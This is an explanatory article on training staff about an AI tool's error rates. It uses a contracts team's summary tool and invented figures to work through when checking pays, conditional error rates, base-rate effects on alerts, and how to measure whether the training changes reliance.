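# Training staff on an AI tool's error rates, and whether it changes how they check its work

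## What is calibration training, and what is it meant to change?

Calibration training teaches the users of a particular AI tool how often the tool is wrong, and on what kinds of work. It aims to match their trust to the tool's reliability, so that they accept its output when that is reasonable and check it when checking is worthwhile. The idea predates the tools employers now apply it to, and grew out of research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control systems, where people relied too much on some machines and refused to use others.

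Suppose eight people in a company's contracts department use a language-model tool to condense long agreements to a page. Their manager tells them that it gets about one summary in twenty wrong. What should they do differently that afternoon?

Giving up the tool would sacrifice nineteen good summaries to avoid one bad one, and people who summarise contracts by hand make mistakes as well. Reading every agreement in full next to its summary would catch nearly everything, but then the tool has saved nobody any time. The sensible response depends on what each member was doing before. Someone who had been forwarding summaries without ever opening the agreement should now open it at least sometimes, above all where a mistake would be expensive. A colleague who had privately assumed that a third of the summaries were wrong, and so reread everything, has just learned that she can probably check less.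 The same announcement ought to push these two people in opposite directions, so a rise in the team's total checking would not by itself be a sign of success. (How much checking a given rate justifies depends on what a check costs and what a missed error costs.)

The team also can't tell from the announcement which summaries are wrong. On average, two of the forty summaries each day will be wrong, and a daily spot check of ten chosen at random will find one about every second day. To do better than random checking, the team needs some way to guess which summaries contain errors.

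### Error rates, average and conditional

The manager's one in twenty is an *error rate*, or base rate of error, which is the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong on a stated kind of task. The task has to be stated because a tool that does well on leases may do badly on loan agreements. Somebody also has to decide what counts as wrong. A renewal date that is off by a month is wrong by any standard, but it is a matter of opinion whether a summary is wrong if it spends one line on a liability cap when a lawyer would have spent five. A strict reader and a lenient one could get quite different error rates from the same hundred summaries.

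An average error rate also hides differences between kinds of document. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four-fifths of the team's agreements are short, clean documents, on which 2.5% of the summaries are wrong, and the rest are scans full of tables, on which 15% are wrong. The average is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%, the figure the manager quoted. The 2.5% and the 15% are *conditional error rates*, meaning rates within one recognisable kind of case. "Scans full of tables" is a *failure pattern*, a describable kind of case on which the tool is wrong unusually often. On a day with forty summaries, checking only the eight scans would catch, on average, 1.2 of the two expected errors, while checking eight summaries at random would catch 0.4. Calibration training can therefore mean teaching staff the average alone or teaching them the conditional rates as well.

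### Trust, reliance and checking

Researchers distinguish *trust*, which is an attitude, from *reliance*, which is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and have something to lose. The review borrows a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. This matters for training because a course works on beliefs, and trust and intention lie between those beliefs and the behaviour the employer is paying to change.

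How much someone trusts a tool can differ from how much they rely on it. A member of the contracts team may distrust the summary tool but rely on it anyway because the agreement is ninety pages long and the meeting starts in ten minutes. For similar reasons, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, that researchers should measure reliance separately rather than infer it from ratings of trust.

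*Over-reliance* is accepting an output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting one that is right. If a tool's summaries are right nineteen times in twenty, someone who accepts them all unchecked will never under-rely but will over-rely on every error. Raees and Papangelis do not call this appropriate reliance, because the user is merely complying. They keep the term for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and who act on the difference. The ability to tell the two apart, called *discrimination*, is separate from the general level of trust, so a user can become more suspicious of every summary without getting better at spotting the bad ones.

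*Verification* means consulting evidence independent of the tool before accepting its output. For the contracts team, that evidence is the agreement itself, or perhaps a colleague who has read it. Rereading the summary skeptically does not count, nor does asking the tool whether it is sure.

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. This definition depends on a judgement about how much checking would be right, so a missed error does not prove complacency. Lee and See mention an argument by Neville Moray, a researcher on human supervision of machines, that people who monitor a system imperfectly may be balancing the effort of checking against the chance of a failure as well as they can. A team member who skips the check on a routine, low-value renewal and so misses an error has over-relied, by the definition above, but may still have made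 a sensible decision.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong recommendation without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, an AI summary of an agreement gives the last day for notice as 1 March, and someone puts that date in the calendar without checking the agreement, which says 1 February. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the summary leaves out an exclusivity clause and nobody looks for one. Omission errors seem harder to prevent through training, because nothing on the page would arouse suspicion.

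Some writers use "automation bias" more loosely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, apply it to any tendency to over-rely on an automated system, including the reduced vigilance that others call complacency. In one of their examples, which involves no AI, 736 UK sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution for embezzlement because people trusted the Post Office's faulty accounting system over substantial contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues also quote a researcher on the case who blames management rather than the technology, which is a reason not to expect user training alone to solve the problem.

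### Where the idea comes from

Early research on automation describes people relying on it too much or too little. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost any benefit the controllers could have brought. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave these failures the names still used today. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they found is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so most alarms are false and people learn to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley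 wrote that understanding misuse and disuse could, among other uses, lead to better training.

The idea that trust should match capability is older still. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, trace calibrated trust to a 1987 paper by Muir and describe it as the state in which a user's trust corresponds exactly to what the system can do. Lee and See plotted this on a diagram, with the automation's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Above the line is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. They advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. The same applies to trainers, who can fail by making staff too sceptical as easily as by making them too trusting.

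Because it is not enough for trust to match a tool's capability on average, Lee and See added two further measures. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone who trusts an excellent tool and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. A contracts officer with high specificity would trust the tool on plain clauses, doubt it on tables, and reconsider both judgments after a software update. A single error rate of one in twenty can improve calibration in Lee and See's sense, but not specificity, which requires error rates broken down by function or time.

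The idea has since entered AI policy. Kahn and colleagues argue that automation bias gets worse when users misjudge what a system can do, and recommend that organisations set and maintain qualification standards for users' understanding.

### Neighbouring kinds of training

Most of what employers offer as AI training is general AI literacy rather than calibration training. A literacy course covers what AI systems are, roughly how they work, what risks they bring and perhaps what company policy permits. It may well warn that these systems make mistakes. But a member of the contracts team could pass it with full marks without knowing whether the summary tool is wrong one time in five or one time in five hundred, and those error rates call for very different checking habits.

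A prompt-writing course teaches people to get better output from a tool. If it succeeds, it changes the error rate itself, so a rate the employer measured before the course may no longer be accurate.

This training is most likely to be confused with an older kind, also called calibration training, that concerns the trainee's own judgement. People answer questions, state how sure they are of each answer, and learn from feedback until about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. The training need not involve a tool. The skill still matters to the contracts team, because a reviewer who overrides a summary is judging her own reading to be better than the tool's, and whether she is likely to be right depends on both error rates. Lee and See treat self-confidence as an influence on reliance separate from trust. A reviewer who knows the tool's error rate exactly but overrates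 her own reading will still reject good summaries.

### The four links

For the manager's announcement to improve the team's work, four things have to hold:

1. The rate is correct for the work that the team does.
2. The members come to believe it.
3. They can apply it to the summary in front of them.
4. They act on it, by checking the agreement or overriding the summary.

A measured error rate can be wrong without anyone noticing. The vendor may have tested the tool on news articles, or may have replaced the underlying model since the test. The sample may have been too small. If someone examined a hundred summaries and found five wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to about 11%, and a team should probably act differently at 2% than at 11%. If the figure is wrong, training that persuades staff to believe it makes matters worse.

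Whether staff believe the error rate they are told also depends on what they see for themselves. At an error rate of 5%, the chance that a user's first twenty summaries are all correct is 0.95^20, or about 36%. So roughly three members of the team of eight would see no errors in their first twenty summaries, and might reasonably wonder whether their manager had exaggerated. Users who never open the agreements will notice even fewer errors, since they catch only those that are obvious from the summary. Lee and See also advise trainers to take account of gossip about a system, because it shapes people's trust before they have used the system much.

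A staff member who believes the error rate still has to use it when deciding what to check. "One in twenty" applies equally to all forty of the day's summaries, so it gives no reason to open one agreement before another. Lee and See recommend teaching operators a system's expected reliability and, separately, how situations affect what the system can do. The second recommendation addresses this problem. Without that training, users have only the stakes and their own theories about what a bad summary looks like to guide them.

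Calibration training is also meant to change what staff do, but they can know a tool's error rate and still not check its work. Kahn and colleagues retell an episode from 2016, when Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried out the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system. He wrote in an email that he had grown comfortable enough to miss his exits while absorbed in messages and calls, and added that he knew this was "not a recommended use". He knew an instruction rather than an error rate, but the gap between knowing and doing is the same. Lee and See point out that lack of time, or the effort an action takes, can stop people from acting on an intention. An older paper, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), attributes bad choices partly to operators misjudging the value of each option and sometimes not recognising that they have a choice.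 A contracts officer who no longer thinks of opening the full agreement has stopped recognising that choice, even if she can recite the tool's error rate.

Some of the obstacles to acting do not come from the user. Parasuraman and Riley had a third term, *abuse*, for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance, and they held that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. A manager who announces the error rate but sets a daily quota that leaves no time to open an agreement has created this kind of problem, and a better course will not solve it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the earlier experiments, gives a more pessimistic view of the fourth link, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

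## What does an error rate tell a user about when to check?

An error rate can't settle by itself whether an output is worth checking. The answer also depends on how good the check is, what it costs, and how much a missed error costs. Write *p* for the tool's error rate, *s* for the chance that a check catches an error when there is one, *L* for the loss from an uncaught error and *c* for the cost of a check. Someone who accepts an output unchecked has an expected loss of p × L. Someone who checks it pays c every time, and still has an expected loss of p × (1 − s) × L, because some errors get past the check. The check therefore prevents p × s × L of loss on average, and it pays when

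p × s × L > c

Repairing a caught error usually takes some time too, so strictly L is the loss over and above the cost of the repair.

### A worked example in minutes

Suppose that a member of the contracts team needs 5 minutes to check a summary against its agreement, that the check catches 80% of errors, and that each uncaught error wastes an hour of somebody's time later. At an error rate of 5%, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. That is less than the 5 minutes it takes, so she should accept the summaries unchecked. Checking would save time overall only if the error rate were above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 10.4%.

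Her colleague had assumed that the tool was wrong 20% of the time. At that rate, a check would save 9.6 minutes, so he was right to check everything. Once he learns that the true rate is 5%, he should stop checking. Calibration training that led him to stop checking altogether would have worked as intended.

The result reverses if an uncaught error wastes ten hours. At the same 5% error rate, a check saves 24 minutes, and checking saves time whenever the rate is above about 1%. So the same error rate can justify accepting a routine renewal unchecked and reading every page of an acquisition agreement.

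Underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. With an hour at stake, someone who believes the rate is 5% when it is 20% loses 4.6 minutes per summary by skipping worthwhile checks, while the reverse mistake wastes 2.6 minutes per summary on checks that take more time than they save.

### How thorough a check, and at whose expense

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of chains of AI agents, derives a version of the rule for choosing how thoroughly to check. It finds that a more thorough check is worthwhile only if catching the additional errors saves more than the extra checking takes. Suppose that a 15-minute reading catches 95% of errors and the 5-minute comparison catches 80%. If the error rate is 25% and a missed error loses an hour, the extra ten minutes of checking save an average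 of 0.25 × 0.15 × 60 = 2.25 minutes, so the quick comparison is enough. If a missed error loses ten hours, they save 22.5 minutes, so the longer reading is worthwhile.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends this by letting the worker choose how long to check. In the model, a worker who keeps looking finds an existing error after 5 minutes on average, and should stop when another minute of looking would save less than a minute of later trouble. If an uncaught error takes up 600 minutes later and a caught one takes 10 to repair, the formula gives about 9 minutes of checking at an error rate of 5% and about 16 minutes at 20%. Below 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves. Above that threshold, a worker who follows the policy spends less time checking a better tool, so she lets errors through at the same 0.85% however good the tool is. A better tool therefore makes the work faster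 but no more accurate, until its error rate is low enough that it needs no checking.

In this model, workers also lose more time by trusting the tool too much than by trusting it too little. With the same inputs and a true error rate above 8.5%, a worker who thinks the rate is a tenth of its true value loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one who thinks it is ten times the true value loses about 7. These results are deduced from assumptions about how people search, and Lijo, an independent researcher, tested some of them only on an AI reviewer, which is weak evidence about staff. It seems plausible that too much trust would lose people more time too, but how much more depends on the assumptions.

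A second AI model could greatly reduce the work of checking, but it is hard to know what share of errors it would catch. *Why AI Is Still Confidently Wrong* (2026), an article by the consulting firm AlixPartners, recommends the practice because AI models tend to fail in different ways. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that when the two models share failure modes, they make the same errors and the checking looks more effective than it is. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested the simplest version, in which a tool rereads its own work, using four language models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. Adding a second pass, in which the model compared its output with the source and corrected it, left average accuracy at 94.8% and nearly doubled the running time.

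How much a user checks can also depend on who bears the loss from an error. If a wrong summary wastes ten hours of a client's time but has no consequences for its author, the author may know the exact error rate and still check less than the firm would want. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes shallow review as the rational response when a missed defect feels remote, even for a reviewer who intends to be careful. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) say reliance depends on people's views of the model's correctness, their own correctness and the payoffs. Teaching staff an error rate can change their view of the model, but it doesn't change the payoffs.

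### Why an average cannot say which output to doubt

Suppose the tool summarizes a hundred agreements with an average error rate of 5%, and ten of the agreements have later amendments. If it gets 25% of those ten wrong, that is 2.5 summaries on average. The other ninety summaries contain the remaining 2.5 errors, a rate of about 2.8%.

If an uncaught error loses an hour, a five-minute check saves an average of 0.25 × 0.8 × 60 = 12 minutes on a summary of an amended agreement and about 1.3 minutes on any other summary. A team that knows only the average error rate should check nothing, because it would expect each check to save only 2.4 minutes. If it also knows the two conditional rates, it should check the ten summaries of amended agreements, which takes 50 minutes and saves about 120. Checking ten summaries chosen at random would take just as long and save about 24.

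Knowing the conditional rates helps here because one is above the break-even rate of 10.4% and the other is below it. If an uncaught error lost the team ten hours instead of one, both rates would be above the break-even rate of about 1%, and the team should check all hundred summaries whether or not it knew about the amendments. In the one-hour case, even the best policy lets about three of the five errors through, which is acceptable only if an uncaught error really does lose the team just one hour.

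To use a conditional rate, staff have to recognise the hard cases. They can be taught the tool's failure patterns, or the tool can state its confidence in each answer so that reviewers can start with the least confident. In Ahuja's test, a reviewer had to inspect all the output of tools that gave no confidence, but only about 49% when the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence. That policy kept the remaining errors within 1% of the items in 17 of 20 set-ups. For summaries of real company filings, though, the stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The contracts team's work is summarising, so stated confidence may be of little use to them.

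### Why "95% accurate" misleads for alerts

The gap between average and conditional rates is widest for tools that search for something rare. Suppose the team's tool also scans 1,000 incoming agreements for an unlimited indemnity clause, which appears in ten of them (a *prevalence* of 1%). The tool flags 90% of the agreements that contain the clause (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*).

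Of 1,000 cases, ten are real, and the tool flags nine of them. It also flags 5% of the other 990, which is 49 or 50 false alarms. Only nine of its 58 or 59 alarms are real, or about 15%.

The vendor could still truthfully call this tool 95% accurate, since it gets about 950 of the 1,000 agreements right. A tool that never flagged anything would get 990 right. A user who hears "95% accurate" and assumes an alarm is 95% likely to be real has confused the share of all agreements the tool gets right with the share of its alarms that are real.

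Users can decide what to check by looking separately at how often the tool is wrong when it raises an alarm and when it doesn't. About 85% of alarms are false, so a 5-minute check that catches 80% of the false ones is worthwhile if acting on a false alarm would waste more than about 7 minutes. About one in 940 unflagged agreements contains the clause. Checking those agreements, with the same time per check and catch rate, would be worthwhile only if missing a clause would waste nearly 100 hours, which it might if the clause is an unlimited indemnity.

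The false alarms arise as much because the clause is rare as because of the tool. If 200 of the 1,000 agreements contained the clause, the same tool would raise 180 real alarms and 40 false ones, so about 82% of its alarms would be real.

### Putting the figures into natural frequencies

In percentages, the same calculation uses Bayes' theorem:

P(clause | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

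Most people can't do this calculation unaided. The counts in the previous example, such as nine real alarms out of 58 or 59, are *natural frequencies*. They come from sorting one group of cases step by step, so they still show how rare the clause is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, found that this format makes the calculation simpler. They argued that nobody can judge whether the mind is capable of such reasoning without specifying how the information is presented.

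A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that about 5% of people solve problems of this type when they get probabilities, and about 25% when they get natural frequencies. Rewording alone helps a lot, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong.

Vendors and technical reports usually give percentages, so staff may also need to learn to convert them into natural frequencies. In a 2001 training study, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found that people improved more when taught to use natural frequencies than when taught to use probabilities, particularly some weeks after the course. The results were less encouraging in a later, larger trial, *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025), which assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four computer-based courses or to no course, and tested them before, immediately after and about eight weeks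 later.

For students with average school mathematics, the estimated share of correct answers began at 15%. A course on natural frequencies alone raised it to 56%, but eight weeks later it had fallen to 34%, compared with 25% for students who had taken no course. By then, law students who had taken the course no longer did better than those who had taken none. A course using ordinary probability trees worked about as well as the one on natural frequencies. Students did best after a course that combined natural frequencies with a "double tree", a diagram that splits the cases by whether the condition is present and then regroups them by test result. They scored 72% after the course and 57% eight weeks later.

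Participants in the trial by Steib and colleagues answered written problems and did not have to decide whether to check an AI tool's alarm. An employer could avoid most of the difficulty by converting the vendor's figures once and telling staff that about nine in every 59 alarms are real. A short course might still help staff who have to read vendors' figures themselves.

### Where the rate should come from

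All of these calculations need an error rate for the work that staff actually do, and a vendor's benchmark score may be a poor substitute. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is less certain because the benchmark includes only some of those questions. A company's documents may not belong to that population. Benchmark questions can also leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Partly for this reason, NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

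Alexander (2026), in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, reports that legal AI tools consistently perform differently on actual legal work than their benchmark scores suggest. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which sells a legal AI tool and was promoting its own benchmark, so the claim is partly marketing. But it is also a vendor's admission about the figures buyers usually see.

Ahuja's test shows how much the error rate can vary between tasks that one office might give to the same tool. The table lists the rate for each of the four tasks with an exact answer key, averaged over all models and set-ups. The last column applies the rule using the contracts team's invented figures of an 80% catch rate and an hour's loss.

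| Task | Accuracy | Error rate | Minutes saved by a 5-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fixed fields from fund documents | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Screening names against a reference list | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.8 |
| Classifying clients under financial rules | 88.9% | 11.1% | 5.3 |
| Reconciling balances with transaction logs | 79.9% | 20.1% | 9.6 |

On these figures, checking is worthwhile for reconciliation, barely worthwhile for classification, and not worthwhile for the other two tasks. But Ahuja describes a missed match in name screening as a regulatory incident, which would take far more than an hour to deal with, so a firm should probably check that work despite the low error rate. The sample was modest, and the documents for these four tasks were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so real error rates are likely to be higher.

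Ahuja counted errors per item. If a document contains twelve items, each with an independent 1.7% chance of being wrong, it has about a 19% chance of containing at least one error. By the same arithmetic, an AI agent that is 95% accurate at each step completes a ten-step task without error only about 60% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should stop such an agent to confirm its work. In its model, the best schedule is to check nearly every step when accuracy per step is 70% or less, and only at the end when it is 99%. Staff therefore need to know whether a "5%" error rate means 5% of fields, steps or finished documents.

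### Measuring it locally

To measure its own rate, the contracts team would draw a random sample of recent summaries and have people who know the work compare each one with its agreement. Collecting only the summaries that users complained about would miss the errors nobody noticed. The scorers also need a definition of "wrong", and Lijo's is a practical one: anything the owner of the task would send back. Having a second expert score part of the sample would help, because experts make mistakes too. Ahuja found an error in one answer key that had caused two models to be marked wrong for correct answers and had made a third look perfect because that model made the same mistake.

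The result should come with a confidence interval. For five errors in a hundred, the interval is 2% to 11%, which just includes the break-even rate of 10.4%. Twenty errors in four hundred give a narrower interval, about 3% to 8%, so the team can be fairly sure that routine checking takes more time than it saves when a missed error would waste an hour.

Estimating a separate error rate for each kind of document takes a larger sample than estimating the average. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten amended agreements, and three errors among ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The team should therefore sample the amended agreements separately. If it scored 100 of them and found 25 errors, the range would be about 17% to 35%, well above break-even. To calculate the overall average, it would weight each kind's error rate by that kind's share of the work.

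Showing that a tool needs no checking is harder still. Lijo calculates that, for the 0.85% threshold in his example, a team would have to check 352 summaries in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the tool's error rate was below the threshold.

### How long the rate stays valid

A measured error rate describes one model, with one set of prompts, on one mix of work. In Ahuja's test, accuracy on reconciliation ranged from 31.9% to 98.6% depending on the model. The model that scored 31.9% got 92.7% across all the tasks together, so changing models could sharply reduce accuracy on one task while overall accuracy stayed high. Prompts may matter too. Reconciliation accuracy was 83.3% with a plain request and 80.2% when the prompt also asked for sources and confidence, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

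The average can also go out of date even when the tool hasn't changed. If amended agreements rise from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100, the contracts team's average error rate goes from 5% to about 9.4%, while the conditional rates stay at 25% and 2.8%. This is another reason to teach conditional rates, because staff who know them don't need new figures every time the mix of work shifts, though they do when the vendor replaces the model.

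Vendors don't always announce such changes, so some measurement has to continue. In a separate document on monitoring deployed AI systems, NIST (2026) calls such measurement necessary to confirm that the systems work as expected in real use and to track drift. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the document lists the difficulty of detecting gradual decline among the obstacles. Detection is difficult partly because samples are small. Suppose the team scores twenty random summaries a month and investigates whenever it finds three or more errors. If the error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the team would catch the change in only about one month in three, and at an unchanged 5% it would still get a false alarm about one month in thirteen. Scoring a larger sample right after any known change to the model or the prompts would give a quicker answer.

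## How can one tell whether the training worked?

An employer can judge calibration training by what staff say about the course, what they believe about the tool, how they treat its outputs, or how good the finished work is. The evidence gets stronger, but also harder to collect, in roughly that order. The weaker measures are still useful when errors keep getting through after a course, because they can help show whether staff never believed the error rate or believed it but had no time to check.

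### Satisfaction and self-rated skill

A feedback form can show that the course was confusing or that staff thought the figures were made up, but not whether anyone now checks differently, because people can be happy with a tool and hardly check it at all. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) logged how people used the references that several AI chat systems attach to their answers. Satisfaction was high on most of the systems, although even ChatGPT's users, who checked the most, had a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%.

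Staff members' ratings of their own skill are harder to interpret. A contracts officer who finishes the course sure she can spot a bad summary may have learned to do so, or may have gained only the overconfidence that leads reviewers to reject good ones. A colleague who rates himself lower than before may have realized for the first time that a wrong summary can read as smoothly as a right one.

### Beliefs about the error rate

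A useful test is to ask staff how many of the next hundred summaries will contain an error, and to compare their answers with the measured rate. If the true rate is 5%, and half the staff answer "none" while the other half answer "ten", the average answer is correct even though everyone is wrong. The employer should therefore average each person's distance from the true rate, not the answers themselves. An answer within the measured rate's confidence interval should not count as a mistake.

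When asked to estimate the tool's error rate, staff can repeat the trainer's figure without believing it. They are less likely to do so if asked again some weeks later, or about one kind of document. But even a sincere and accurate estimate of the average error rate doesn't show that a person can apply it to a particular summary.

### Predictions about single cases

To test whether staff know where the tool fails, a trainer can show them an agreement without its summary and ask how likely the tool is to get it wrong. Some researchers propose scoring users on such predictions. The percentage of correct predictions can mislead, though, because if 5% of summaries are wrong, someone who always predicts a correct summary will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about where the tool fails.

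Asking for probabilities doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier example, the tool gets 25% of amended agreements wrong and about 2.8% of the others. A user who gives every agreement a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on average, but her forecasts don't help her choose which to check. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. She would score 0.0475, and a colleague who knew both rates would score 0.0431. That is only 9% better, although ten checks guided by the two rates save five times as much time as ten random ones. A trainer would learn more by counting how many of the tool's errors fall among the agreements each person marks as risky.

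A good prediction is still not a check. The test prompts people to think about risk, and on an ordinary afternoon nobody does.

### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

To measure reliance, the tester needs a set of AI outputs already known to be right or wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that staff accept, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. The set needs both kinds of output, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of wrong ones.

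*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a test could be. The paper combines ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, which looks careful, but took its advice only 34% of the time if it was right. On these averages, they were wrong in about 14 of every 100 cases because they rejected good advice, and in about 3 because they accepted bad advice. Training that made these people more sceptical would probably have made their decisions worse.

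### Telling suspicion from discrimination

If a trained user rejects more of the wrong outputs, she may have become better at recognising them, or she may be rejecting more outputs overall, including correct ones. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study people who must catch an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

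Signal detection theory assumes that each output arouses some doubt in the user. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some right outputs arouse more doubt than some wrong ones. The user rejects any output that arouses more doubt than a personal threshold, called the *criterion*. If she lowers the criterion, she catches more errors but also rejects more good work. To catch more errors and reject less good work, she needs a better way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which moves the two distributions further apart. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"), and it is zero if she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones.

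Write H for the share of wrong outputs that she rejects and F for the share of right outputs that she rejects. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where c is the criterion and Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.3) is about −0.52. A high c means that it takes a lot of doubt to make her reject an output.

Suppose the test has 100 summaries, of which 10 are wrong. Before training, a user rejects 3 of the wrong ones and 5 of the 90 correct ones. H is 0.3 and F is about 0.056, so d′ is −0.52 − (−1.59), or about 1.07. The table compares her with two people who started the same and then took the course. The last column assumes that a missed error wastes an hour and that rejecting a correct summary wastes ten minutes.

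| User | Wrong ones rejected (of 10) | Right ones rejected (of 90) | d′ | c | Mistakes | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3 | 5 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 12 | 470 |
| Trained, more suspicious | 6 | 19 | 1.06 | 0.27 | 23 | 430 |
| Trained, more discriminating | 6 | 5 | 1.85 | 0.67 | 9 | 290 |

Both trained users catch six errors, twice as many as before, so an employer who counted only caught errors would rate them equally. But the suspicious user's d′ has hardly changed. He has lowered his threshold for rejecting a summary, and he makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the untrained user. The discriminating user rejects no more good summaries than before.

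General suspicion can still be worthwhile. The suspicious user catches three more errors than the untrained user but makes 14 more needless rejections, which is a net gain if a missed error costs more than about 4.7 times as much as a needless rejection. In the table it costs six times as much, so the suspicious user does slightly better overall. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best criterion depends on the payoffs. It also depends on how common errors are. With these costs and an error rate of 10%, the best c for someone with a d′ of 1.07 is about 0.38, so the untrained user was too trusting and the suspicious user is close to the best he can do.

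Knowing the tool's average error rate can therefore help a user set her threshold, but it can't raise her d′, which measures how well she distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones. To raise it, she needs something else, such as knowledge of the tool's failure patterns.

The formulas assume that both distributions of doubt are normal and equally wide. If they aren't, a change in threshold alone can alter d′. A tester can check these assumptions by asking people how sure they are about each output, not only whether they accept it.

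### Relying too often, or in the wrong cases

Spotting a wrong output helps only if the user can do better herself, and d′ doesn't take that into account. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a measure that does. They look at cases where the user has formed her own answer and the tool's answer differs. Her *reliance level* is the share of these disagreements in which she goes with the tool. They then compare her results with three standards:

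- The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the tool or always following the user's own answer, whichever does better overall.
- The *rational benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who works out, from everything visible in each case, which of the two answers is more likely to be right.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score that this ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the tool exactly as often as the real user did.

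Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer and the tool disagree about 100 dates, and that one of them is right each time. Sixty of the dates are in clean documents, where the tool is right 54 times. The other 40 are in scans, where the tool is right 8 times and the reviewer 32 times. Always following the tool gives 54 + 8 = 62 right answers, which is the baseline. Following the tool on the clean documents and the reviewer on the scans gives 54 + 32 = 86, which is the benchmark.

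The real reviewer follows the tool 70 times, on 50 clean documents and 20 scans. If her choices within each kind are no better than random, she can expect 66 right answers, 20 short of the benchmark of 86. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the tool 70 times would follow it on all 60 clean documents and only 10 scans, and would get 80. The 6 answers between 80 and the benchmark are the reviewer's *reliance loss*, which comes from following the tool too often. The other 14 are her *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 24, which gives 0.25 and 0.58. Persuading this reviewer to trust the tool less would address only the reliance loss, the smaller of the two.

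They applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than was best, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is typical, training that corrects only the general level of trust would improve performance very little.

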